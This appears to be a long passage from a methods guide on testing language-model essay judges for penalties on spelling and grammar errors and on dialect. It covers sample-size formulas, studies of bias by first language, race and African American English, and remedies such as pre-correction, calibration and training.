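Here *n* is the number of pairs, *s* is the standard deviation of the score differences and *d* is the smallest penalty that matters, in points (not Cohen's *d*). The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a penalty that doesn't exist to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of finding one that does. If the differences have a spread of 0.5 points, a test for a 0.1-point penalty needs

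n = (2.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1)² = 14² = 196 pairs

Detecting a 0.2-point penalty takes 49 pairs, and detecting a 0.05-point penalty takes 784. Unpaired texts would require far more. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across essays, detecting a 0.1-point difference between two separate groups takes about 1,570 essays in each.

The value of *s* has to come from a small pilot test. The researcher can instead simulate the experiment with different sample sizes, as Walsh and Ivan did. They found that 500 answers would be enough to estimate Cohen's *d* with a 95 per cent confidence interval less than 0.2 wide.

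Adding more texts usually helps more than scoring the same texts repeatedly. Suppose the true penalty varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.3, and random noise raises *s* to 0.5. Scoring every version four times lowers *s* to about 0.36, so 102 pairs are enough instead of 196. But this takes 816 scorings, compared with 392 for scoring 196 pairs once. Repeated scoring makes sense when good pairs are harder to get than scores.

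Detecting an interaction takes a larger sample. With half of the pairs in each content group, the difference between the two groups' penalties has twice the standard error of the average penalty. In the crossed example, if *s* is 0.5, detecting the average penalty of 0.45 points would take 10 pairs, and detecting the 0.3-point interaction would take 88.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. Five flawed versions of one essay do not count as five independent pairs, and errors may affect the scores of essays on the same question in similar ways. *MARO* cites a recommendation by Miller (2024) to analyse differences within pairs and to use clustered standard errors, which allow for such similarities.

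### A procedure to follow

Suppose a school wants to know whether a model judge lowers content marks for errors in 250-word answers. The school considers a penalty of 0.1 points on a 10-point scale too small to matter.

1. Write down what the mark should measure, the exact prompt, the model version and the 0.1-point limit before scoring anything.
2. Collect 100 answers with strong content and 100 with weak content, on several questions. Correct them by hand to fewer than 1 error per 100 words, and have two people confirm the content level from the corrected copies.
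3. Make three more versions of each answer: one with 2 added errors per 100 words, one with 8, and a control with harmless word changes. Take the errors from writing by similar students and save a list of them.
4. Recount the errors, compare the lengths, and ask readers who don't know the purpose of the test whether the meaning is the same. Repair or discard any answer that fails.
5. Score about 20 answers in all four versions to estimate *s*, and add more answers if the formula requires them.
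6. Have the judge score every version twice, in separate conversations and in random order. With 200 answers, this takes 1,600 scorings. Average the two scores for each version.
7. For each answer, subtract the score of each version with errors from the score of the control. Average the differences, first for all the answers and then separately for strong and weak content.
8. Report the average with a 95 per cent confidence interval, which is the average plus or minus 1.96 × *s* / √*n*. If the average penalty is 0.12 points and *s* is 0.5, the interval for 200 answers runs from 0.05 to 0.19. The judge does penalise errors, but the test can't tell whether the penalty exceeds the school's limit.
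9. Compare the judge's scores for unedited answers with similar error rates, to see whether the results also make sense for real student writing.

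## Is a group marked down for its errors or for something else?

Suppose a model judge gives native speakers of English an average of 4.0 and later learners 3.4. The native speakers make 2 errors per 100 words and the later learners make 5. An experiment with matched versions shows that the judge takes off 0.1 points for each error per 100 words. The gap then divides into two parts:

gap = penalty × difference in error rate + remainder

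0.6 = 0.1 × (5 − 2) + 0.3

Errors account for half of the gap. The remaining 0.3 points may reflect better content from the native speakers, or the judge may be marking the later learners down for something else, such as their choice of words. The subtraction can't separate these two explanations.

The 0.3 points that run through errors are also unfair if errors are construct-irrelevant, as on a history exam.

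The calculation also assumes that the judge deducts the same amount per error for both groups. Suppose the later learners' essays lose 0.16 points per error instead. Without errors, they would score 3.4 + 5 × 0.16 = 4.2, and the native speakers would score 4.0 + 2 × 0.1 = 4.2. Errors would then explain the whole gap, but half of it would exist only because the judge deducts more for the later learners' errors. Their errors may be more serious, or the judge may be biased. Adding the same errors to essays from both groups would help to show which.

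Graders who don't know the writers' backgrounds can mark the content of corrected copies to estimate how much of the remaining 0.3-point gap comes from content. If the native speakers' content is better by the equivalent of 0.2 points on the judge's scale, 0.1 points are left to explain. If the later learners' content is better by 0.1 points, the unexplained gap grows to 0.4.

The studies of first language and race described below compared the model's scores with human scores. They didn't measure error rates, so they can't show whether a group was marked down for its errors or for something else.

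### First-language gaps on TOEFL essays

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained on 480 marked essays. The model scored 12,100 other essays from the TOEFL test, 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 first languages.

These groups differ in proficiency. Human raters had put 61 per cent of the German speakers' essays in the top band, compared with 17 per cent of the Japanese speakers'. Gayed therefore compared only essays that the raters had put in the same band. The model still gave higher scores to speakers of European languages (German, French, Italian and Spanish) than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

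| Human band | Human scores in the band | European lead in the model's scores | Lead that real proficiency might produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.0 to 2.0 | 0.21 | about 0.11 |
| Medium | 2.5 to 3.5 | 0.33 | about 0.17 |
| High | 4.0 to 5.0 | 0.30 | about 0.23 |

Gayed gives two possible explanations. The European writers may really be better within each band, since the bands are wide, or the model may react to features of the writing that the rubric doesn't cover.

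The last column is a rough estimate of how much of the lead the first explanation, real proficiency, could account for. If each group's human scores follow a bell curve, the share of essays in each band implies that the European writers average about 0.49 points higher overall, but only 0.02, 0.09 and 0.17 points higher within the low, medium and high bands. Human marks are also noisy, so a medium mark is more likely to be an underestimate when the writer comes from a stronger group. If the marks have a reliability of 0.8, the best estimate of the real difference in proficiency in each band is four-fifths of the within-band figure plus a fifth of the overall one. In the high band, that is 0.8 × 0.17 + 0.2 × 0.49, or about 0.23 points. Real proficiency could then explain about half of the lead in the lower two bands and three-quarters of it in the high band.

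Gayed ruled out one other cause, the mix of writers' first languages in the training essays. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost equal numbers of these essays (56 and 52), but the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. As Gayed notes, Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) found that a version of GPT-3.5 also overrated German speakers more than the other three groups they tested. Since both models favoured German speakers, the cause may lie in the writing itself.

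Surface errors are one possible explanation for the gap. If each extra error per 100 words lowers the score by 0.1 points, the East Asian writers would have to make 3 more errors per 100 words than European writers in the same band to produce a gap of 0.3. Nobody has counted the errors, so they could explain most of the gap or almost none of it. TOEFL partly measures correct English, but the human raters had already taken errors into account. If errors did cause a gap within a band, the model would therefore be giving them more weight than the raters did.

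### Does GPT-4o mark writers down when it recognises them as non-native?

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o to guess from an essay whether the student was a native speaker. GPT-4o scored the same essay in a separate session, without seeing its guess. The 5,592 essays came from American students in grades 6 to 12, and 561 of the writers were non-native speakers.

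GPT-4o guessed correctly whether the writer was a native speaker 82 per cent of the time, averaged over six essay topics. Always answering "native" would have been more accurate, because 90 per cent of the writers were native speakers. GPT-4o did better than that on only one topic, distance learning, where it was right for 86 per cent of the essays and 75 per cent of the writers were native speakers.

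Among essays where GPT-4o had correctly guessed whether the writer was a native speaker, its scores were further from the human marks for non-native writers than for native ones, by an average of 0.21 points on a scale from 1 to 6. Among the other essays, its scores were further from the human marks for native writers, by an average of 0.04 points. Yang and colleagues also compared students with the same human score, and again found a significant overall gap between the two groups only when the guesses were correct.

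This could mean that GPT-4o treats writers differently when it recognises them as non-native, but the same pattern would appear if GPT-4o were harsher on errors than the human raters, whoever made them. The study didn't control for error rate, and a non-native writer is probably easier to recognise when the essay contains many errors. One way to separate the two explanations would be to have GPT-4o score the same essay twice, labelled once as a native speaker's work and once as a learner's.

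The evidence is also limited for most topics. Five of the six had between 26 and 60 non-native writers each, and two-thirds of all the non-native writers wrote about distance learning. Yang and colleagues cite Yancey and colleagues (2023), an earlier study of GPT-4 that found no significant difference in bias between first-language groups.

### GPT-4o and Asian American students

FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays* describes a study by Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of the testing organisation ETS. They had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays by students in grades 8 to 12, using the same 6-point scoring guide as the human raters. GPT-4o's scores averaged 2.8 and the humans' averaged 3.7. Asian American students averaged 3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from the humans, a gap of 1.1 points, compared with about 0.9 for white, Black and Hispanic students. Before rounding,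 the gap for Asian American students was about a quarter of a point larger than for the other groups.

These groups are defined by race, not first language, and many Asian American students are native speakers of English, so the result can't show how GPT-4o treats English learners.

Errors do not obviously explain the Asian American students' shortfall. These students had the highest human scores, and stronger writers usually make fewer errors per 100 words. If these students also made fewer errors, an error penalty would have reduced their shortfall, and comparing students with equal error rates would widen the unexplained gap. This remains a guess without error counts.

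Scale compression is a more likely cause. The human raters gave 732 essays the top score of 6, but GPT-4o gave it to only three. A judge that rarely uses the top of the scale lowers scores most for whichever group writes best. The Asian American students' human average was about 0.6 points above the overall average. If GPT-4o's scores rose by only 0.6 points for each human point, these students would lose 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 points more than average, almost exactly what Johnson and Zhang found. Comparing students of different races who had the same human score would test this.

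### Dialect forms that checkers flag as errors

Dialect forms need separate treatment because they aren't mistakes. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) describes African American English (AAE) as a systematic variety with its own rules, and notes that schools routinely assess children who speak it against mainstream norms. In AAE, "she be drinking" means that she usually drinks. An editor who changes it to "she is drinking" turns it into a claim about this moment.

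A grammar checker built for standard English may flag dialect forms as errors. Here are two invented students whose essays have equally good content. The judge takes off 0.1 points for each mistake per 100 words and the same for each dialect form.

| | Writer of standard English | Writer of AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes per 100 words | 5 | 2 |
| Dialect forms per 100 words | 0 | 3 |
| Flags per 100 words | 5 | 5 |
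| Points lost | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The AAE writer made only two mistakes and should have lost 0.2 points. The other 0.3 points lost are a penalty for dialect. A researcher who matches essays by flags will miss this penalty, because they will pair these two students, see equal scores and wrongly conclude that the judge is fair. A researcher who uses flag counts to estimate how much of a group gap comes from errors will also miss it, because they will attribute the dialect penalty to errors.

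The solution is to count mistakes and dialect forms separately:

gap = error penalty × difference in mistakes + dialect penalty × difference in dialect forms + remainder

Software alone can't tell dialect forms from errors. "She sing" may be regular grammar in one student's dialect and a learner's mistake in another student's essay, so someone who knows the dialect has to read each flagged phrase in context. An examiner may decide to mark dialect forms down on a test of standard written English, but the study should still report that penalty separately from the penalty for errors.

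### Is it the dialect or just non-standard text?

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested whether dialect alone changes how a model judges a writer. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and a standard English translation of each, and asked models what the writer of each text was like. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". No prompt mentioned race.

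The models associated the AAE versions with words such as "lazy", "ignorant" and "stupid". The dialect also affected decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was the defendant's statement, GPT-4 convicted 50 per cent of defendants who used AAE and 35 per cent of those who used standard English.

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024, preprint) includes several experiments that test whether the models judge any departure from standard English negatively. They measure how much more strongly a text evokes the stereotypes of African Americans recorded in a 1933 study than its standard English version does. A value of zero means no difference.

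| Text compared with standard English | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|
| AAE tweets | 0.097 |
| Standard tweets with random changes to about a quarter of the words | 0.048 |
| Stories rewritten in AAE | 0.029 |
| Stories rewritten in Appalachian English | 0.015 |
| Stories rewritten in Indian English | 0.006 (not significant) |
| "She be drinking" (AAE) | 0.111 |
| "She sing" (AAE) | 0.013 |
| "He am going" (an invented error) | −0.005 (not significant) |

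The tweets with random changes were much harder for the models to predict than AAE, but they evoked the stereotypes only half as strongly. "He am going", which is wrong in standard English but isn't an AAE form, had no effect. A general dislike of errors can't explain this pattern.

It could still explain part of the effect, since the noisy tweets scored well above zero. Hofmann and colleagues point out that some random changes create AAE forms by accident, such as by deleting "is". The noise also did not resemble a student's mistakes. In the table, the AAE form closest to a common learner's error is "she sing", which had the weakest effect of the eight AAE features tested.

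The comparisons with noise and other dialects used only GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which are now many generations old. They also measured how the models judged a speaker, not how they marked an essay. A judge might take a mark off for "he am going" without applying any stereotype. So the experiments show that dialect can trigger stereotypes that errors don't, but they don't measure how many points an essay in AAE would lose.

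### Newer models and reward models

The pattern persists in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models, including Llama 4. All of them rated texts in AAE as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated. Fourteen also rated the AAE texts as less credible, which could affect the mark for an argument.

Results for reward models are less clear. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of them on the same answers in mainstream English and in AAE. Given two answers, the models chose the one preferred in the data set 4 percentage points less often, on average, when the answers were in AAE. When a program had translated the answers, all 17 models scored the mainstream versions higher, with Cohen's *d* between 0.44 and 1.03.

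The preference for mainstream English largely disappeared with texts that people had written in AAE and then translated into mainstream English. Six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no significant difference. Mire and colleagues think this is probably partly because the texts were mostly social media posts, with no question for the model to judge them against. The program's translations into AAE may also have been awkward, since AAE speakers rated the naturalness of one of its two stages at only 3 out of 5 in an earlier check. If so, a penalty for clumsy sentences, which are something like errors, could here too be mistaken for dialect bias.

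*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) also found no consistent direction of bias. Reward models scored isolated words found only in African American English (AAE) higher than those found only in standard English. In full passages of reasoning, the penalty for AAE depended on the task and the model. Yang also found that language models as recent as GPT-5.5 solved reasoning problems less accurately when the question was in AAE. A judge with the same weakness might miss a good reason in an AAE essay and lower the content mark without any prejudice against the writer.

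To test a model judge for dialect bias, researchers should start with essays that speakers of the dialect wrote themselves. Other speakers should then check that versions rewritten in the standard language keep the meaning.

### When human scores share the bias

Most of these essay studies treat the human mark as correct and count any extra gap in the model's scores as bias. This method fails if the human graders are biased too. Suppose an AAE essay and a standard one both deserve a 4, but human graders give the AAE essay 3.7. A model that also gives it 3.7 will appear fair, and one that gives it 3.9 will appear to favour AAE writers, even though 3.9 is still below the score the essay deserves.

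It is realistic to worry that a group is marked down for something other than its errors. Errors lower human graders' content marks too. Hofmann and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people judged a speaker giving an alibi to be less educated and less trustworthy when he used African American English.

In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) examined GPT-4o's scores for about 5,200 essays from ASAP 2.0. GPT-4o scored Asian and Pacific Islander students well above Black students (a *d* of 0.71) and English learners somewhat below other students (0.34). The human marks showed similar patterns. Burleigh and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT's bias was minimal, but acknowledged that the gap between Black and Asian students could reflect biased rating or real differences in performance. The human raters had received anti-bias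 training, which makes bias less likely but doesn't rule it out. The analysis also didn't control for error rate, so it couldn't have detected an error penalty shared by GPT-4o and the raters.

Marks from graders who see neither the errors nor the dialect are a better standard for a content mark. These graders can mark corrected copies of learners' essays and standard English versions of AAE essays, as long as the rewriting keeps the content. For a test of written English, graders need the original text, so the best available check is to have several graders from different backgrounds mark it.

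### Correcting a group gap with a human-scored subsample

Good human marks for every essay are expensive, but a random subsample is enough to correct the averages. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the model scores every essay, people score a random few from each group, and the researcher calculates for each group

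corrected average = model's average for all essays + average of (human score − model score) in the subsample

The averages at the start of this section were 4.0 for native speakers and 3.4 for later learners. If human marks in the subsample are 0.1 points above the model's for native speakers and 0.3 above for later learners, the corrected averages are 4.1 and 3.7. The gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.4, so the model had widened it by 0.2 points relative to the human marks.

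The subsample has to be large enough to measure that difference. If the gap between human and model scores has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, 100 human-scored essays per group give a margin of error of about 0.22 points, so the 0.2-point difference could be due to chance. With 400 per group, the margin falls to 0.11.

This correction is needed even when the model agrees closely with human graders. In Arawjo's simulations, several common agreement statistics were highest in the same conditions where uncorrected scores produced the most false findings. A small bias against one group hardly lowers overall agreement, but in a large sample it can create a statistically significant gap.

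A poor model judge adds little to the human marks. Arawjo suggests using a model judge only if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and never if it is below 0.2. On ASAP set 1, the squared correlation is 0.32 for Llama 3 (correlation 0.57) and 0.01 for GPT-3.5 (correlation 0.12).

The correction moves the model's averages towards the human marks, whatever the graders reward. If the graders in the subsample take points off for dialect, the corrected gap will include that penalty, even if the model applied none. For a content score, the graders should therefore mark copies with the errors fixed or the text rewritten, while the model scores the originals.

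## Can a model be made to ignore errors?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model judge to grade only the content and ignore spelling and grammar. In the experiment by Jadhav and colleagues, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 still penalised errors when given this instruction. To find out whether the instruction reduces the penalty at all, researchers have to test the same judge with and without it.

### Instructions

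*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for hedging, a feature of style. Seven models scored answers to job interview questions from 1 to 5. Each answer had a confident version ("My greatest strength is problem-solving") and a hedged one ("I think one of my strengths is problem-solving"). The instruction was to give equally strong answers the same rating, hedged or not. A longer prompt added three example pairs and a request to explain the reasoning. The table shows how many more points the confident answers got.

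| Model | No instruction | Instruction | With examples and reasoning | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 | (not trained) |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.30 | 1.12 | 0.96 | (not trained) |
| OLMoE | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Phi-4 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
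| Average | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.23 |

The instruction reduced the average gap by about a tenth, and the longer prompt reduced it by almost a quarter. But the instruction widened the gap for Command R+ and OLMoE, and the longer prompt widened it for Gemma and Llama 3.1. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, because each figure comes from 20 simulated interviews per version.

The same study also tested answers with articles such as "a" and "the" removed, a change much closer to a surface error than hedging is. Four of the seven models scored these answers significantly differently from the originals, but the researchers tried their remedies only on hedging.

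Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had models rate tweets in African American English and their standard English versions on traits such as intelligence. Asking for fair ratings often reduced the gap between the two versions, but the effect depended on the wording of the request and varied between runs. The gaps were generally larger when the models saw both tweets together, with the average Cohen's *d* rising by 52 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.

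These results concern hedging and dialect, so they don't show how much an instruction reduces an error penalty. It is still worth including one, since a warning helped trainee teachers on some scales. It is also worth having the judge score one text at a time. But each judge needs its own test, because the same instruction can help one model and make another worse.

### Correcting the text before scoring it

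If a corrector removes the errors before the judge scores the content, the judge can't penalise them. If spelling and grammar also count, a separate request for a conventions score uses the original text.

Here is an invented answer to the airship question, with four errors in 15 words:

> Airships was hard to dock because the wind swing them around. And there gas burn.

Suppose the rubric gives up to four points for content, one for each of two obstacles and one for each explanation of why that obstacle was a problem.

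1. The corrector changes only the errors: "Airships were hard to dock because the wind swung them around. And their gas burns."
2. The judge gives the corrected text 3 out of 4 for content. The student named both obstacles and explained the wind, but didn't say why burning gas was a problem.
3. In a separate request, the judge gives the original 1 out of 4 for conventions.
4. A formula combines the marks with weights that the school chose in advance. With 80 per cent for content and 20 per cent for conventions, the total is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 25 = 65 per cent. On a reading test, conventions would have no weight and the total would be 75 per cent.

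A less careful corrector might write "And their flammable gas endangered the crowds below." This would raise the content mark to 4 and the total to 85 per cent, although the student never mentioned any danger to people.

Even a small edit can change what an answer means. If a student writes "Airships could dock because the wind was too strong", a corrector might insert "not" and turn a wrong answer into a right one. Limiting the number of edits wouldn't prevent this. The corrector should leave such sentences alone and flag them for a teacher.

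Unnecessary changes are common. Wisniewski, Solarski and Nowakowski (2025), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction with a Single LLM*, tested 17 small models with three prompts in four languages. The prompt that asked for minimal changes did best in 32 of 36 comparisons. The researchers also measured how well the models left correct sentences alone, using F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

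F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 here combines precision, the share of unchanged sentences that were already correct, with recall, the share of correct sentences that the model left unchanged. With the best prompt, the average F1 for English was 0.34. A program that changed nothing would have scored 0.59, because 41 per cent of the sentences were already correct. Larger models have the same weakness, as Karpo and Chernodub found with GPT-5.4.

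Over-correction affects students unequally. Essays with more errors give the corrector more occasions to rewrite, so students who make more errors may get the most credit for ideas they didn't express. Correction could then raise their scores above what they would have earned without errors. A person should compare a sample of corrected essays with the originals and reverse any change that adds a claim or a reason.

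The corrections can also help with the conventions mark. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) describes sorting them by type and giving that information to a scoring program.

There is less evidence on how correction affects scores. Correcting misspellings by hand didn't improve the older software that Horbach, Ding and Zesch tested, but that software had learned from answers with the same common misspellings, so the result may not apply to a language model. Wisniewski and colleagues tested the quality of the corrections, not their effect on scores.

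### A separate request for each trait

A model usually gives all its trait scores in one reply. Each score depends on the text before it, including earlier scores, so a low mark for language can influence the next mark. Asking for each score in a separate request prevents this.

Sunkavalli tested separate requests for each of the five traits, using six of the cheaper models on 125 Brazilian exam essays. This lowered the median halo statistic from 0.31 to 0.16, and the statistic fell for five of the six models. This method requires five requests per essay instead of one.

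The essays were unaltered, so the test doesn't show whether separate requests reduce the effect of errors on content marks. *MAGIC* (2025) uses a separate grader for grammar and mechanics, with its own rubric, but a grader that marks only content still receives every misspelling unless it is sent a corrected copy.

Naming a trait in the prompt may not be enough to isolate it. Huang and colleagues compared the internal activity of 25 small models when they read good exam answers and versions made worse on one trait, such as grammar. The difference gave them a pattern of activity for each trait. Adding the grammar pattern while a model read an answer with bad grammar raised the answer's score, but adding the vocabulary pattern raised it almost as much. Across all comparisons, the matching pattern's advantage over a mismatched one was less than 0.01 points, or about 2 per cent of its effect.

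This experiment gives only indirect evidence about content marks. The models had no training in following instructions, and they gave one overall score, which better vocabulary should raise anyway. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with separate trait scores to find out whether the spelling pattern also changes a content mark.

### Calibration on human-scored essays

To calibrate a judge, a school has people mark a sample of essays, subtracts the judge's average score on those essays from the human average, and adds the difference to all the judge's scores. Sunkavalli tested this with 12 models on the Brazilian exam, which is marked from 0 to 1,000. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the models' scores and the human marks on 400 other essays.

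| Human-scored essays used for calibration | Typical difference, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first 10 essays. Calibration removes a judge's overall harshness, but not its disagreement with people about particular essays. The two parts combine as

typical difference² = average difference² + spread of the differences²

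Claude Sonnet 4.6's typical difference was 243 points, and its average difference was 189. Since 243² ≈ 189² + 153², removing all of its harshness would still leave a typical difference of about 153 points.

The remaining disagreement matters most near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheaper models wrongly failed 56 per cent of all essays. Calibration on 100 essays reduced this to 10 per cent but raised the share wrongly passed from 1 to 16 per cent. Calibration also has to be repeated when the model changes. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than version 4.5.

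Adding the same number of points to every score can't remove a penalty that depends on errors. Suppose two essays both deserve 4.0 for content, but one has 1 error per 100 words and the other has 7. A judge that takes off 0.1 points for each error per 100 words gives them 3.9 and 3.3. The average is 0.4 points too low, so calibration adds 0.4 to both, making them 4.3 and 3.7. This corrects the average, but the scores are still 0.6 points apart, and the first essay now scores higher than it deserves.

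Stretching the scale doesn't help either, because a formula that uses only the judge's score can't tell a 3.3 caused by errors from a 3.3 caused by weak content. The formula has to include the error rate, with *k* for the added points and *b* for the penalty per error per 100 words:

corrected score = judge's score + k + b × error rate

In the example, *b* is 0.1 and *k* is 0, so both essays get 4.0. The value of *b* should come from matched versions, not from a regression on ordinary essays. Mistakes by the error checker would also affect the marks. For example, three false flags per 100 words would add 0.3 unearned points. None of the calibrations that Sunkavalli tested used error rates.

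### Scoring from a list of content features

Another approach is to ask the judge whether an answer contains particular points, instead of how good it is. For the airship question, those points could include "says that the wind was a problem" and "says that the gas could burn". A formula then turns the judge's replies into a score, so a misspelling matters only if it stops the judge from recognising a point.

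The system that Walsh and Ivan tested works roughly this way and tolerated heavy misspelling, although the design may not be the only reason. Huang and colleagues describe a related design in the Duolingo English Test, where each feature that a language model measures counts towards only one part of the writing score. Each feature's effect on the total can therefore be traced, but they don't report testing the design with added errors.

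If an item on the list reads "explains the danger clearly", grammar could still affect the content mark. "Says that the gas could burn" leaves less room for that. Giving the judge a rubric and a reference answer isn't enough by itself. Deng and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 both, and typos still reduced its agreement with human marks.

Someone has to write a list for each question, which is practical for reading tests and science questions. It is harder for open essays, because a student may give a good reason that nobody thought to include. A general item such as "gives a reason for the claim" avoids this problem, but a weak reason then earns the same credit as a strong one.

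### Training on pairs that should get the same score

Researchers can also train a judge to give two versions of a text the same score. Kharchenko and colleagues did this with five of their seven models, using the hedged and confident answers. The average gap between the two versions' scores fell from 0.55 to 0.23 points for these five models. The paper reports a larger drop, from 0.67, because its starting average includes two large models that the researchers lacked the resources to train.

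The training rewarded the model for giving the two versions similar scores and similar internal representations. It also favoured low scores, but didn't reward agreement with human marks. A judge that gave every answer a 1 would have met these goals perfectly, so a smaller gap between scores doesn't alone show that the trained models were still useful. Some pairs also differed in content. In one, only the confident answer mentions task management tools, so equal scores may be wrong.

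Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had originally given the standard English one. Cohen's *d* fell for about half of the 12 traits and rose for others. They calculated *d* by dividing the average change by the spread of the changes, so a higher *d* doesn't necessarily mean a larger gap.

In *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, Fan and Yun (2026) used real essays instead of matched versions. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on groups of three essays: one by a native speaker, one by an English learner with almost the same human score, and one with a clearly different score. The training brought the model's representations of the first two closer together and pushed the third away.

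On a scale from 0 to 1, the original model underrated high-scoring learners by 0.103 more than it did native speakers. Training reduced this gap to 0.062 and raised quadratic weighted kappa from 0.73 to 0.76. A stronger version of the training reduced the gap by about as much but lowered kappa to 0.72.

Matching essays by human scores doesn't teach a model to ignore errors. If those scores include a penalty for errors, the model learns to copy the penalty.

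None of these three experiments trained a judge on essays with and without added spelling and grammar errors. To do this, researchers could take corrected essays with human content marks, add errors at several rates and keep the same mark for every version. The training set would also need essays with different content marks, so that the judge learns to distinguish stronger content from weaker content.

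### The check for any remedy

A remedy has to pass two tests. Matched versions should get equal content scores, and texts with different content should still get different ones. The crossed design tests both. The table starts with the judge from the earlier crossed example and adds invented scores, out of 10, after two possible remedies:

| | Before | Remedy A | Remedy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong content, clean | 8.0 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
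| Strong content, with errors | 7.4 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Weak content, clean | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Weak content, with errors | 4.7 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| Average penalty for errors | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Average difference for content | 2.85 | 2.90 | 0.20 |

Remedy B removes the whole penalty for errors, but the judge then gives strong and weak content nearly the same score. Remedy A is better, although a small penalty remains. If the flawed versions scored higher than the clean ones, the remedy would have overcorrected, for example because a corrector had added reasons to the text.

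The confidence interval for the average penalty should lie entirely within the limit that the school has set. A penalty that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the scores are equal, since a small test can miss a real penalty. Suppose the limit is 0.1 points in either direction, the average penalty is 0.02 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 200 pairs, the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.05 to 0.09, so the remedy passes. With 50 pairs, it runs from −0.12 to 0.16, so the school can't tell whether the penalty is within the limit.

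The content test should include small differences, such as one missing reason, because even a poor judge can distinguish an excellent essay from an irrelevant one. Both tests need essays that played no part in writing the prompt, calibrating the judge or training the model. They should also include new kinds of errors, since a model trained to ignore misspellings may still take marks off for missing articles.
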